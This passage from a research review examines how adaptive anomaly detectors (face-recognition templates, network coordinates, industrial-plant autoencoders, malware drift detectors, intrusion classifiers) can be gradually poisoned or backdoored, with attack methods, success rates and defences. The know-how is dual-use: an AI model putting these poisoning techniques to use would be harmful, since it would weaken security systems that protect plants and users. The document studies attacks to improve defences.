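| 250 | attack fails |

A limit on how fast the model absorbs new data would produce this pattern. Larger steps move the victim faster until the filters begin to reject them. However, Chan-Tin and colleagues had loosened the filters, which leaves an attacker more room. They raised both thresholds to 5 because the values Zage and Nita-Rotaru had used, 1.5 and 4, rejected too many honest replies on PlanetLab.

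Attackers who controlled 6 per cent of the machines also used the method to split the network into two groups that appeared to be far apart. When they controlled 11 per cent, one of their machines was the victim's nearest neighbour in 41 per cent of checks. In a file-sharing program, the victim would look for a file on that machine first.

### Trusted machines and witnesses

The 2011 study also tested two defences that rely on more than a machine's own history. In one, a trusted 8 per cent of the machines exchange data only with each other and work out how prediction errors normally behave. The other machines use these results in a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value in a noisy series, and reject a reply if its error is too far from the prediction. In simulations with up to 20 per cent attackers, the median error hardly changed, and the filter flagged very few of the false replies.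 But the attack had split the network into two groups, which was not visible in the median error. By the end, machines were on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other group as from the centre of their own.

The trusted machines in this scheme protect the filter's settings from poisoning, but ordinary machines still learn their positions from untrusted peers. Such a frozen reference limits the error in each reply, but not the total when many small errors add up in the same direction.

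The other defence, Veracity, assigns seven witnesses to each machine. The witnesses measure their delay to the machine, and other machines accept its reported position if at least four witnesses find an error below 0.4. With 15 per cent attackers on PlanetLab, the ratio between the two distances rose to 3, yet no check failed because the attackers stayed within the 0.4 tolerance, which allows for honest measurement errors.

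### Faces that update themselves

A face-recognition system stores a template, a set of measurements of its user's face, and accepts a new image if it is similar enough to the template. Because a face's appearance changes with age, lighting and beards, some systems update the template with accepted images. This is a gated update, in which an accepted image both grants access and affects which images are accepted later.

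In *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues gradually poisoned the templates of a simple PCA-based face verifier. The attacker presents a series of fake faces, each close enough to the current template to pass, until the system accepts the attacker's own face. The same method can lock out the rightful user. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013), Biggio, Didaci and colleagues extended the attack to other matchers, users with several templates and attackers with less information.

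Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (*Biometric Backdoors*, 2020) object that these attackers could feed altered images straight into the system, and that anyone able to do that could log in with a photograph of the user without poisoning anything. Their own attacker has one photograph of the victim and stands in front of the camera wearing glasses with coloured frames, which change what the system measures. The attacker also wants the victim to keep getting in, because a locked-out user would probably enrol again and erase the poison.

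Their systems use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, which then go to a simple matcher. The attack poisons only the matcher. Lovisotto and colleagues tested three networks with three matchers and 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. The template kept every accepted image, either with equal weights or with more weight on recent ones. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without the glasses. The table gives the success rates, with the range across the three networks.

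| Matcher | After 1 injected image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, equal weights | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Centroid, recent images weigh more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest stored image, equal weights | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest stored image, recent images weigh more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| One-class support vector machine, equal weights | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
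| One-class support vector machine, recent images weigh more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The centroid results agree with the bounds in the previous section, where forgetting old data made the attack easier. After three injected images, favouring recent images raised the attack's success rate from at most 20 per cent to at least 55 per cent. The support vector machine is a partial exception, because favouring recent images lowered the attack's success rates after ten injections.

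Matching against the nearest stored image is the least secure choice. Once an image is added to the template, the system accepts anything within that image's radius, so the attacker can advance by up to a full radius with each added image. Adding genuine images doesn't undo this, because the poisoned ones are never removed.

Honest use protects a centroid much more. Ten injected images can move the average of ten clean ones by up to 0.67 radii under the growing-mean formula, but the average of 1,000 clean ones by only 0.01. Lovisotto and colleagues set their thresholds with templates of ten images. If a phone had stored a year of its owner's unlocks and weighted them equally, ten injections would move the centroid very little.

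These success rates are for an attacker who knows the network and the matcher. Attacks prepared on a different network worked in about 15 per cent of cases. The tests used photographs from a face dataset, with the glasses added digitally.

### Which checks stopped the face attack

The similarity test alone did not stop the attack, because every injected image was designed to pass it. A limit on failed attempts helps only if the attacker often misjudges the boundary. Lovisotto and colleagues gave their attacker a rule for choosing images, learned from ten other pairs of people, and the system accepted about 80 per cent of the images chosen this way.

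A detector that checks the direction of template changes worked better. Poisoned images all push the template towards the attacker's face, while genuine images usually scatter in different directions. The detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks after two injections. Its equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally common, was between 7 and 14 per cent. Some genuine changes, such as ageing, may also move a template steadily in one direction.

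Lovisotto and colleagues also mention systems that ask for a PIN or password before updating the template. An attacker without the PIN or password can't add anything, but the user has to type it in each time.

### What the attackers needed

The attackers controlled different things, so their shares of the data aren't directly comparable.

| Target | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | Share of the data |
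|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone traffic | traffic on one flow | load on one entry link | 4 to 10 per cent extra load on the flow's links |
| Network positions | the replies of some machines | the victim's position | 5 to 20 per cent of machines |
| Face templates | what the camera sees | network, matcher and one photograph | up to ten images in a row |

The shares for backbone traffic and network positions are close to the 5 to 15 per cent of web requests that Kloft and Laskov calculated for the centroid. A share of 5 per cent may be hard to reach on a busy website but easy to reach in a file-sharing network, where one person can pose as many machines. The attacker targeting face recognition has the easiest task, because nobody else uses the camera during the attack.

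The number of inputs an attacker needs also depends on the detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives estimates of the smallest number an attacker can expect to need against one-class support vector machines and two methods that look for regions with few data points, and tests the estimates on standard datasets.

### Evidence from systems in service

None of these studies reports a gradual poisoning attack on a detector in real use. The PlanetLab experiments came closest because they ran on live machines across a real network, but the researchers installed the system and supplied the attackers themselves. Vuze, a popular file-sharing program, used the same coordinate software without the added filters, and Apple's Face ID updates its templates after successful unlocks. The researchers report no attacks on either product.

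The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. When a boiling-frog attack succeeds, the detector raises no alarm, so the operator would have to discover the poisoning from the damage that follows or by comparing the current model with an older one.

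## Are neural-network detectors harder to poison?

Attackers can also poison neural-network detectors gradually. In the first experiments on industrial plants, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020, *Can't Boil This Frog*) attacked autoencoders that monitor such plants and concluded that these detectors resist poisoning better than networks that classify images or malware. But with Demetrio and other colleagues, they later reported in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) that most attacks succeeded against nearly the same network.

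Kloft and Laskov proved how many inputs an attacker needs to poison the centroid detector. The autoencoder studies have no such proof. They use an algorithm to search for poisoning inputs, and a failed search doesn't prove that no attack would work.

### A false water level

Most of the evidence comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its dataset contains 51 signals recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a false sensor reading makes a tank appear nearly empty, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows.

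In both studies, the attacker can falsify one sensor's readings, and the controller and the detector receive the same false values. The attacker also knows the network, its settings and when it retrains.

The detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs short sequences of readings from a few related sensors. Its score at any moment is the largest reconstruction error among these sensors. To limit false alarms, such detectors usually raise an alert only if the error stays above the threshold for several readings in a row. Both studies scaled the plant's normal readings to a range one unit wide and used a threshold of 0.2 in most tests, so in those tests an error had to exceed a fifth of a sensor's normal range to count towards an alert.

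The detector uses a gated update. At each retraining, it learns from the latest part of the old data plus any new readings that raised no alert.

### Why the poison has to pass as normal

Suppose the network reconstructs the water level as 0.5 and the attacker wants the detector to accept a report of 0.1. That report gives an error of 0.4, so the detector flags it and excludes it from the training data. A report of 0.35 gives an error of 0.15, so it passes and enters the training data. If retraining lowers the reconstruction to 0.42, the attacker can report 0.25 next. Once the reconstruction has fallen to 0.3, a report of 0.1 passes.

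A neural network is harder to poison than a centroid because it reconstructs whole sequences of readings. The sequences overlap, so each false reading appears in several of them and has to fit with the readings before and after it. If the signal repeats in cycles, the poison must cover at least one full cycle. A "poison sample" in these studies is therefore a long run of false readings. The retrained network must also keep accepting ordinary readings, since a burst of false alarms would warn the operator. When retraining caused false alarms, the researchers added clean data until the alarms stopped.

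The poison was chosen in two ways. Interpolation starts from normal readings and tries to move halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector flags the result, the algorithm tries a smaller step. Otherwise, it adds the sample to the training data, retrains the network and continues from there. The other method, back-gradient optimization, runs the network's training steps backwards to estimate how a small change in the poison would affect the trained network's error on the planned attack. It then changes the poison in the direction that reduces this error most.

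### The case for robustness

Kravchik and Shabtai first tried both methods on artificial waves. The attacker could make the detector accept a false value at the wave's lowest point or on its slope, but could not push the wave noticeably above its normal peak when the network worked on short overlapping sequences. The attacker needed more poison as the amount of clean training data grew, almost in proportion. In one set of tests, on waves between −1 and 1, a change of 0.4 took more poison samples than there were training samples.

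Kravchik and Shabtai then tried ten attacks from SWaT. Most involved readings far outside the normal range, so they reduced the attacks to see whether milder versions would work. They found poisoning inputs that worked for four, all well below their original size. One of the four hardly counts, because its error was below the threshold before any poisoning, and it failed when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. The other three failed when the network also modelled two more related sensors.

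Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons. Physical laws relate the sensors' readings to one another, so a false water level conflicts with the recorded flow into the tank. The network also had few parameters, so it may have been impossible to change its response to the attack without also changing its response to normal data.

The extra sensors support the first explanation. The second is a conjecture, since they didn't compare networks of different sizes to test it. They also didn't attack image or malware classifiers themselves, so their comparison with those fields relies on other researchers' experiments, which had different attackers and goals.

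### Most attacks succeed in 2022

Kravchik and colleagues retested seven of the SWaT attacks, all of which changed the reported level from a water-level sensor by 83 to 100 per cent of the sensor's normal range. They also used BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network, and WADI, a scaled-down real one. They tried each attack on neural networks that modelled sequences of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings, which gives 28 settings for SWaT and four each for BATADAL and WADI.

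| Dataset | Interpolation succeeded | Poison samples | Back-gradient succeeded | Poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 25 of 28 | 1–39 | 20 of 28 | 1–21 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 4 | 1–8 | 3 of 4 | 1–40 |
| WADI | 3 of 4 | 1–3 | 4 of 4 | 18–135 |

The simpler method did slightly better overall, but on artificial waves, back-gradient optimization usually achieved larger changes with less poison. Kravchik and colleagues think its small steps suit signals that depend closely on each other, while larger steps work better on real sensors, whose readings are more loosely related.

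In one SWaT attack, the false level sinks gradually. This was the only attack that neither method could hide in every setting. At the usual threshold of 0.2, one or two poison samples hid it regardless of sequence length. At a threshold of 0.1, both methods failed on sequences of length 10 or more.

In 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai wrote that even a long search couldn't make these detectors accept a significant anomaly without causing false alarms. The 2022 study found that, given unlimited time, its algorithms could make the network accept any planned attack within the limits of what the network can output.

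### Did the detector change, or the attack?

SWaT attacks 33 and 36 allow a fairly direct comparison of the 2020 and 2022 studies, which both modelled the same four signals in sequences of two readings, with a threshold of 0.2. In 2020 the poisoning failed even after Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the attacks to a size of 0.25, whereas in 2022 one or two poisoning samples were enough for the full attacks. The detector had barely changed, so most of its apparent robustness in 2020 probably came from how the researchers set up the attacks.

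The 2020 and 2022 studies measured the size of a false reading differently. The 2020 study used roughly its distance beyond the sensor's normal range, while the 2022 study used its distance from the true reading. A false reading can therefore be very large by the 2022 measure and still lie within the normal range, where the network has plenty of training data. The attacks also came from different data. The 2020 study built its poison from the attacks recorded in SWaT, which contains only the false level during an attack, not the true one. The 2022 study applied similar changes to normal data, for which the true level was known.

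The network's last layer may matter too. In the 2022 study, it could only output values between −1 and 1, and normal readings lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so poisoning could push the output above or below the normal range. In the 2020 study, normal readings from the plant lay between 0 and 1. If that network had the same last layer, which is likely because both studies took their design from the same earlier work, it couldn't output anything above 1. In one attack the sensor reported 1.814, so the error would have been at least 0.81 however much poison the attacker sent. The results fit this explanation, since four of the six attacks that failed in 2020 raised the reading and three of the four that worked lowered it.

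Limiting the output is a useful defence, and Kravchik and colleagues recommend it. But it doesn't help against a false reading within the normal range, such as a half-empty reading from a full tank.

The threshold in the 2022 tests also favoured the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold for SWaT could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, a quarter of the value they used in most attacks. An operator might still need a threshold above 0.05, since that figure comes from a few days of data and a plant that drifts would need more tolerance.

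### A plant that reacts to the poison

Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a running simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, to try to make it shut down. They did this because a working plant's controllers respond to false readings, which changes the other sensors' readings and can reveal the attack. A recorded dataset doesn't include this response.

In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow of liquid out of a tank for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the sensor reports the true flow again, the valve opens wide and floods the next tank, which triggers the safety shutdown.

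The attacker needed two extra models, one to predict how the other sensors would react to each poison sample, and one to predict whether a sample would shut the plant down too early and when the final attack would work. With these, all four planned attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poison samples. Alerts fell from 276, 73 and 133 to zero in three of the attacks, and from 349 to 71 in the fourth. Those 71 came just before the shutdown, too late to prevent it.

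This shows that poisoning can work even when the plant reacts to the attack, but the attacker had unusual advantages. Kravchik and colleagues trained the shutdown models on about 500 to 20,000 simulated cases per attack. A real attacker would need an accurate simulator of the target plant, because nobody can practice thousands of shutdowns on the plant itself. The detector also monitored only three or four signals.

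### When the attacker doesn't know the network

Kravchik and colleagues also used artificial waves to test whether poison prepared for one network worked on others. It often did, even when the second network used a different training algorithm. In the text, they report that 13 of 32 successful attacks (40 per cent) carried over to one algorithm and 9 (28 per cent) to another, but their table lists only 16 successful attacks, so the rates should be 81 and 56 per cent.

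Poison prepared for short sequences usually worked on networks that used longer ones, but seldom the other way round. It failed in all 70 attempts on a convolutional network, even though that network's error on the planned attack fell by a similar amount. An attacker who knows only that the plant uses some neural network may therefore fail. The tests with different sequence lengths were also easier than a real attack, because all the poison went into the training data at once without first passing the second detector.

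The team proposed three defences: a lower threshold, longer sequences, and two autoencoders with different sequence lengths, with an alert raised if either detects an anomaly. Using sequences of 40 instead of single readings lowered the average F1 score for all SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824. On artificial waves, hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 samples against a network with sequences of 2 and 5 against one with sequences of 22. Hiding it from both together was still possible but took 62 samples.

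### Contaminated training archives

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared neural networks with simpler detectors on SWaT. They studied offline training, in which an operator trains a detector once on archived data and never updates it in service. All 11 detectors learn from normal data only.

They contaminated the archive in three ways. Random injection adds readings from attacks, labelled as normal. Targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. Feature noise slightly alters some of the normal readings. They added or altered a number of readings equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the clean training data. The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest fall under any of the twelve combinations.

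| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based detector | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Robust covariance | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
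| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The autoencoders were less robust than PCA and the support vector machine but more robust than methods that rely on nearby examples. With 1 per cent random injection, the sequence autoencoder's F1 score had already fallen to about 0.44. The other autoencoder's score fell gradually, to about 0.57 at 10 per cent injection. The isolation forest's score did not fall, but it missed 42 per cent of attack readings even after clean training.

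Feature noise did little harm to any detector, which is unsurprising because its standard deviation was only 15 per cent of each sensor's own.

The nearest-neighbour method probably collapsed partly because of how Ozbek and colleagues divided the data. They split the readings at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder, so an attack reading in the training data could come from a second or two before one in the test data. The detector then finds a near-copy of the test reading among its supposedly normal examples. The result is still relevant to a detector that learns from a fault and later encounters the same fault, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks.

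PCA's small loss is consistent with its failure on backbone traffic, because the attacker there tailored the extra traffic to PCA, while here nobody designed the contamination for a particular detector. The contamination also didn't have to pass a gate, and a gated detector would have rejected many of the injected readings. In addition, Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's threshold using clean, labelled data, which an operator may not have.

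### Corrupted examples in a replay buffer

The other recent targets model more than just normal data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that learns normal network traffic and several kinds of attack from labelled examples. The classifier limits forgetting by replaying old examples of each class from a buffer.

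Their attacker can change the stored examples but not the network itself. In the first attack, the buffer holds 1 per cent of each class's training data, and the attacker gives every example in it a wrong label. Accuracy falls from 0.9995 to 0.0053, almost the same as the 0.0052 reached with no buffer at all. The two classes learned last make up 0.52 per cent of the test data, so the network seems to have kept only those.

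The second attack is a backdoor. The attacker adds an unusual timing pattern to some stored examples and labels them as normal traffic. In later updates the classifier learns to associate the pattern with normal traffic, and an intruder can reproduce it by spacing packets the same way. Between 95 and 100 per cent of the traffic with this pattern passed as normal, while overall accuracy stayed above 0.97.

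A novelty detector that replays stored normal examples would face a similar risk if an attacker could alter its store. The store has no labels to flip, but the attacker could insert examples of a planned attack without first getting them past the detector. But Ariffin and colleagues corrupted the buffer again after every learning stage, so their results don't show how long a single corruption would last.

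### Malware drift detectors

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked CADE and Transcendent, two systems that flag programs unlike those used to train a malware classifier. Both model harmless programs and malware as separate classes. CADE uses an autoencoder to place similar programs close together and measures how far a new program lies from the centre of each class. In most tests, an analyst inspects the 500 programs that have drifted most. To succeed, a malicious program must be classified as harmless and stay out of those 500.

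This system retrains on the programs that have drifted most, after an analyst labels them, rather than excluding them. The attacker therefore wants the poisoned programs to be flagged as drifted. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless programs, which the analyst correctly labels as harmless. The retrained classifier may then associate the pattern with harmless software and accept malware that contains it.

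In one dataset, 100 poisoned programs let 87 to 100 per cent of malware with the pattern past the classifier alone. When the classifier was combined with an autoencoder-based drift detector, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to tell the poisoned programs apart to reconstruct them. Because the centre of the harmless class has little room, it moves programs with the pattern further out, where they look more unusual. In a small autoencoder, the average distance of malware with the pattern from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. In a larger autoencoder on the same data, the distance changed little.

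This resistance comes from the detector, but it depends on the network's size, and an attacker can avoid some of it by sending less poison. The attacker in these tests knew only a tenth of the original training data and designed the pattern on substitute networks, without adjusting it to the retrained detector. A better-informed attacker might find a pattern that stays close to the centre.

### Classifiers that adapt at test time

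Some image classifiers adjust themselves to each batch of unlabelled inputs while in use, a technique called test-time adaptation. They sort inputs into known classes and have no separate model of normal data. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) showed that a small share of malicious inputs can make such a classifier mislabel other people's unaltered inputs in the same batch.

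Su and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that earlier attacks relied on unrealistic advantages, such as full access to the model or to other users' inputs. Under assumptions they considered more realistic, the classifiers were more robust than those attacks had suggested.

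## Can a detector corrupt its own model without an attacker?

A detector that updates only on inputs it accepts can corrupt its own model without an attacker. If it accepts a faulty reading by mistake, that reading enters the model of normal and makes the detector more likely to accept similar readings.

The same kind of feedback can also make a detector too strict. Suppose a detector keeps its model fixed but, after each batch, resets its threshold to the 99th percentile of the scores it has just accepted. Each reset cuts off the highest 1 per cent of those scores, so after 69 resets the detector flags half of all normal inputs, although the data haven't changed.

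Whether mistakes die out or multiply depends on how much each one raises the chance of the next. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to measure this effect in detectors with memory banks. The paper is a July 2026 preprint by one independent researcher, and nobody appears to have replicated it or published a criticism of it.

### Two kinds of memory bank

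A memory bank is a store of examples that a detector compares with new inputs. Balachandran tested two kinds. A bank of normal data serves as the detector's model of normal and takes in the most normal-looking inputs from each batch. A bank of supposed outliers takes in the least normal-looking inputs, and the detector raises the score of any input that resembles them. Each bank admits a fixed share of every batch, whatever the batch contains.

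The two detectors differ from the published systems they are based on, so the results may not hold for the original systems. *OODD* (2025) keeps its supposed outliers in a queue ordered by score, while Balachandran's version discards the oldest entries first. In the ordered queue, a real outlier would probably push out a less extreme normal input. *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) starts with a bank of normal training data and adds test inputs it has detected as outliers, whereas Balachandran's version adds the inputs that look most normal.

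The experiments covered 96 settings, each combining an encoder (a network that turns an input into a list of features) with a source of normal data and a source of outliers. The four families of encoders were image networks trained on the normal data, general-purpose image networks, text networks and networks for scanned documents. Outliers made up 1, 5, 10 or 50 per cent of the stream and arrived at random or in bursts. Balachandran ran every combination with five random seeds. The encoders stayed fixed, so only the banks changed.

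### How mistakes accumulate

Let p be a bank's impurity, the share of its entries that the detector admitted wrongly. In a bank of supposed outliers, the wrong entries are normal inputs. If the bank holds n entries and a batch adds m more, of which a share q is wrong, the new impurity is

p' = (np + mq)/(n + m) = p + (q − p) × m/(n + m)

Impurity therefore rises as long as new admissions are wrong more often than the existing entries. Balachandran recorded 4.3 million admissions to the banks of supposed outliers and found that q followed a straight line:

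q = a + bp

Here a is the share of wrong admissions when the bank is clean, and b measures how strongly existing mistakes lead to new ones. Impurity stops changing when q = p, so p = a + bp, which gives the resting point

p = a/(1 − b)

Balachandran proved that if b is below 1, the impurity of a growing bank converges to a/(1 − b), or to 1 if that is smaller. If b is 1 or more, the bank ends up completely corrupted for any nonzero a. Averaged over all the streams, a was near 0.05 and b near 0.945, so the impurity would settle at 0.05/0.055 ≈ 0.91. Without feedback (b = 0), it would settle at 0.05, so feedback multiplies the impurity by about 18.

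The resting point is very sensitive to b. With a = 0.05, it is 0.5 at b = 0.9 and 1 at b = 0.95. Balachandran writes that a was at least 1 − b in every setting, which would mean complete corruption. But the fitted values for three of the four encoder families give resting points of 0.85 to 0.87.

### Forced mistakes and feedback

The averaged rule can't explain how fast the banks filled with mistakes. Under this rule, with b = 0.945, a growing bank has to become about 300,000 times larger before its impurity moves halfway to the resting point. A full bank that replaces 1 per cent of its entries per batch needs about 1,260 batches to move that far. Yet when outliers made up 1 per cent of the stream and came in bursts, impurity typically passed 0.9 within a few batches.

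The figures for each contamination rate give a better explanation. The last column applies the formula a/(1 − b).

| Outliers in the stream | a | b | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

When 1 per cent of inputs are outliers, 94 per cent of admissions are wrong even with a clean bank, because there are too few outliers to fill the places. Feedback adds almost nothing to this error rate. Suppose a detector admits the seven most unusual of every 64 inputs. Each batch contains 0.64 outliers on average, so at least 91 per cent of admissions must be wrong, however good the score is. If the outliers arrive in bursts that fill whole batches, only one batch in a hundred contains any, and 99 per cent of admissions are wrong.

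Feedback matters more at 10 per cent, where it raises impurity from 0.17 to 0.74. Even that slope may be too high, because it seems to combine many settings. Wrong admissions and bank impurity are both high where outliers are hard to recognise and both low where they are easy to recognise, so plotting these settings together produces a rising line even if the bank has no influence on what the detector admits. The problem is worse in the overall average, which also combines the four contamination rates. Balachandran acknowledges that the overall slope near 1 comes from the fixed admission share and not from the encoders.

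The preprint also predicts the lowest contamination rate at which impurity reaches one half, and reports that the prediction was close enough in all 96 settings. This is a weak test because impurity was highest at the lowest rate tried, 1 per cent, so the measured value was about 1 per cent. With no contamination, every admission to a bank of supposed outliers would be wrong.

### What the corruption cost

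Balachandran compared each detector with a frozen version of itself. The worst results came from streams where outliers came in bursts and made up no more than 10 per cent of the inputs. On these streams, detectors with banks of supposed outliers lost an average of 0.163 AUROC. When outliers came in bursts and made up 1 per cent of the inputs, performance fell in all 96 settings, in one of them by 0.41. Repeating the experiments with five new random seeds gave an average loss of 0.114, so the size of the loss depends a good deal on chance.

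These detectors also flagged almost nothing, so an operator would have seen few alerts while detection was failing. The low alert rate is hard to reconcile with Balachandran's explanation of the feedback, in which normal entries in the bank raise the scores of similar normal inputs. At a fixed threshold, higher scores should cause more false alarms.

Banks of normal data did much better in the same streams. They lost 0.026 on average, or 0.028 with the new seeds, and the median loss was only 0.002. Since half the runs lost 0.002 or less, the other half must have lost at least 0.05 on average. The average alone doesn't show whether most of that loss fell on a few runs or was spread across the worse half.

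Balachandran also varied the share of each batch that the detector admits, using 12 settings with bursts and 1 or 5 per cent outliers.

| Share admitted | AUROC loss, supposed outliers | Runs harmed | AUROC loss, normal data | Runs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.082 | 61% | −0.001 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.151 | 79% | 0.002 | 6% |
| 20% | 0.286 | 92% | 0.010 | 15% |
| 30% | 0.307 | 92% | 0.014 | 14% |
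| 50% | 0.367 | 99% | 0.019 | 14% |

The average loss for normal-data banks was higher in the main experiment, at 0.026, possibly because that experiment included streams with 10 per cent outliers, which this test left out.

### Why banks of normal data suffered less

Normal inputs are common, so there are usually enough of them to fill the bank. If 1 per cent of inputs are outliers, a batch of 64 contains about 63 normal ones, and the seven that look most normal will nearly always be normal. The detector is forced to select outliers only when a burst of them fills most of a batch.

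A gate with a fixed threshold avoids even those forced mistakes, because it can reject all 64 inputs. A detector that sets its threshold at a percentile of recent scores has less protection, because a long burst of outliers raises the threshold.

Feedback does occur in banks of normal data when outliers are common. The slope b was 0.04 with 5 per cent outliers, 0.56 with 10 per cent and 0.96 with 50 per cent. The average over all contamination rates was 1.006, which would predict complete corruption if taken literally. The small losses in streams with few outliers are further evidence that the averaged slope predicts poorly for any particular stream.

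These experiments suggest that a detector that models only normal data has a minor risk of corrupting itself while abnormal inputs are rare, but a serious risk when they make up a large share of recent inputs, as could happen during a long fault. The experiments don't cover slow absorption, because neither the normal data nor the outliers drifted during a run. They also used fixed encoders, so the results provide little evidence about autoencoders and other networks that retrain.

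Updating did harm in these tests and brought no benefit. Adding thousands of correctly chosen normal examples changed AUROC by less than 0.005, and even a clean bank of supposed outliers made the ranking worse. A detector has little to gain from updates when normal data stay the same. As a remedy, Balachandran proposes a gate that judges each candidate against a frozen reference, so that the bank no longer influences what enters it.

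### Classifiers that learn from unknown classes

This kind of feedback also affects classifiers that use test-time adaptation. Many of them adapt by making their predictions more confident. If a batch contains an object from a class the classifier was not trained on, the update can make it more confident that the object belongs to a known class. Some methods are therefore designed to filter such objects out of their updates.

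Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested these filters in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. In their main experiment, half the inputs were distorted photographs from ten known classes and half were distorted pictures of house numbers, which the classifier should reject. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups and the share of house numbers that each method's own filter failed to reject.

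| Method | AUROC | Unknown inputs not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 0.779 | – |
| Tent (no filter) | 0.700 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.809 | 91% |
| OSTTA | 0.745 | 47% |
| SoTTA | 0.681 | 32% |
| UniEnt+ | 0.874 | 27% |
| UniEnt | 0.872 | 23% |

All six methods classified the known photographs more accurately than the frozen classifier, which got 81.7 per cent right. But three became worse at recognising the unknown ones. An operator who monitored only classification accuracy would have considered every update an improvement.

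Filter quality doesn't explain which methods got worse. SoTTA rejected about two thirds of the unknown inputs and still had the lowest AUROC, while SAR rejected only 9 per cent and improved on the frozen classifier. How a method uses each input seems to matter more. UniEnt lowers its confidence on inputs it classifies as unknown, so its filter also produces useful training examples.

The form of the classifier's output also affects the result. Tent normally uses probabilities that add up to 1, so a more confident prediction has to favour one of the known classes. Li and Shelhamer replaced these with a separate probability for each class, all of which can be low at once. Even without a filter, Tent's AUROC then rose from 0.700 to 0.830, above the 0.806 of a frozen classifier with the same change.

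No method did best everywhere. On artistic renditions of objects, SoTTA had the highest AUROC, at 0.780, while UniEnt scored 0.392, worse than chance.

Li and Shelhamer also tested bursts of unknown inputs, using a larger set of distorted photographs. In one test, which placed two batches of unknown inputs between batches of known ones, the classifier's loss fell on average by 0.018 for unknown inputs and by 0.0035 for known ones. The classifier was becoming more confident about inputs it should have rejected, but the changes varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.26, so the averages are weak evidence.

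They conclude that the methods are largely insensitive to such bursts. That is true of accuracy on known classes, but less so of the ability to recognise unknown ones. When unknown inputs made up three quarters of the stream, eight of the nine adapting versions had a lower AUROC if those inputs arrived in separate batches than if they were mixed into every batch. Tent's fell from 0.392 with mixed batches to 0.345 with separate ones. Even the frozen classifier scored only 0.435 on these images, so most of the methods had little ability to recognise unknown classes to begin with.

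### Limits of filtering

Better thresholds alone won't fix the filters. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels to find the best threshold for two common scores on four sets of distorted images. The better score sorted 76 per cent of inputs correctly on the easiest set and 61 per cent on the hardest. A method that filters by these scores will therefore learn from many wrongly sorted inputs even with the best threshold, which no operator could find without labels.

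Zhao and colleagues also found that updating a classifier on some inputs can worsen how it handles others. When they made a classifier more confident about inputs it classified as known, the feature vectors of all inputs grew longer. Unknown inputs normally have shorter feature vectors than known ones, and detectors can use this difference to recognise them. Lengthening all the vectors doesn't improve the separation and can make the classifier overconfident about unknown inputs. Even a perfect filter might not prevent this, but the one they used was imperfect, so their experiment doesn't settle the question.

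These results apply only partly to novelty detectors. The classifiers learned several labelled classes before adapting, and they update to make their predictions more confident, which has no direct equivalent in a centroid or an autoencoder. Unknown inputs also made up at least a quarter of most streams, far more than the share of faults in a working plant. But a novelty detector that gates updates by its own scores also makes the most mistakes on inputs close to the boundary, which are the ones that extend it.

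### Keeping every old version of normal

A model can become too permissive even if it never wrongly admits an input. Sekeh and Wisell proved a result of this kind in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). Their model compares images with text descriptions across a series of environments, each with its own classes. Each class has a prototype, a vector computed from its description. An image's score is its highest cosine similarity to any prototype, so a high score here means that the image looks normal. The detector accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold.

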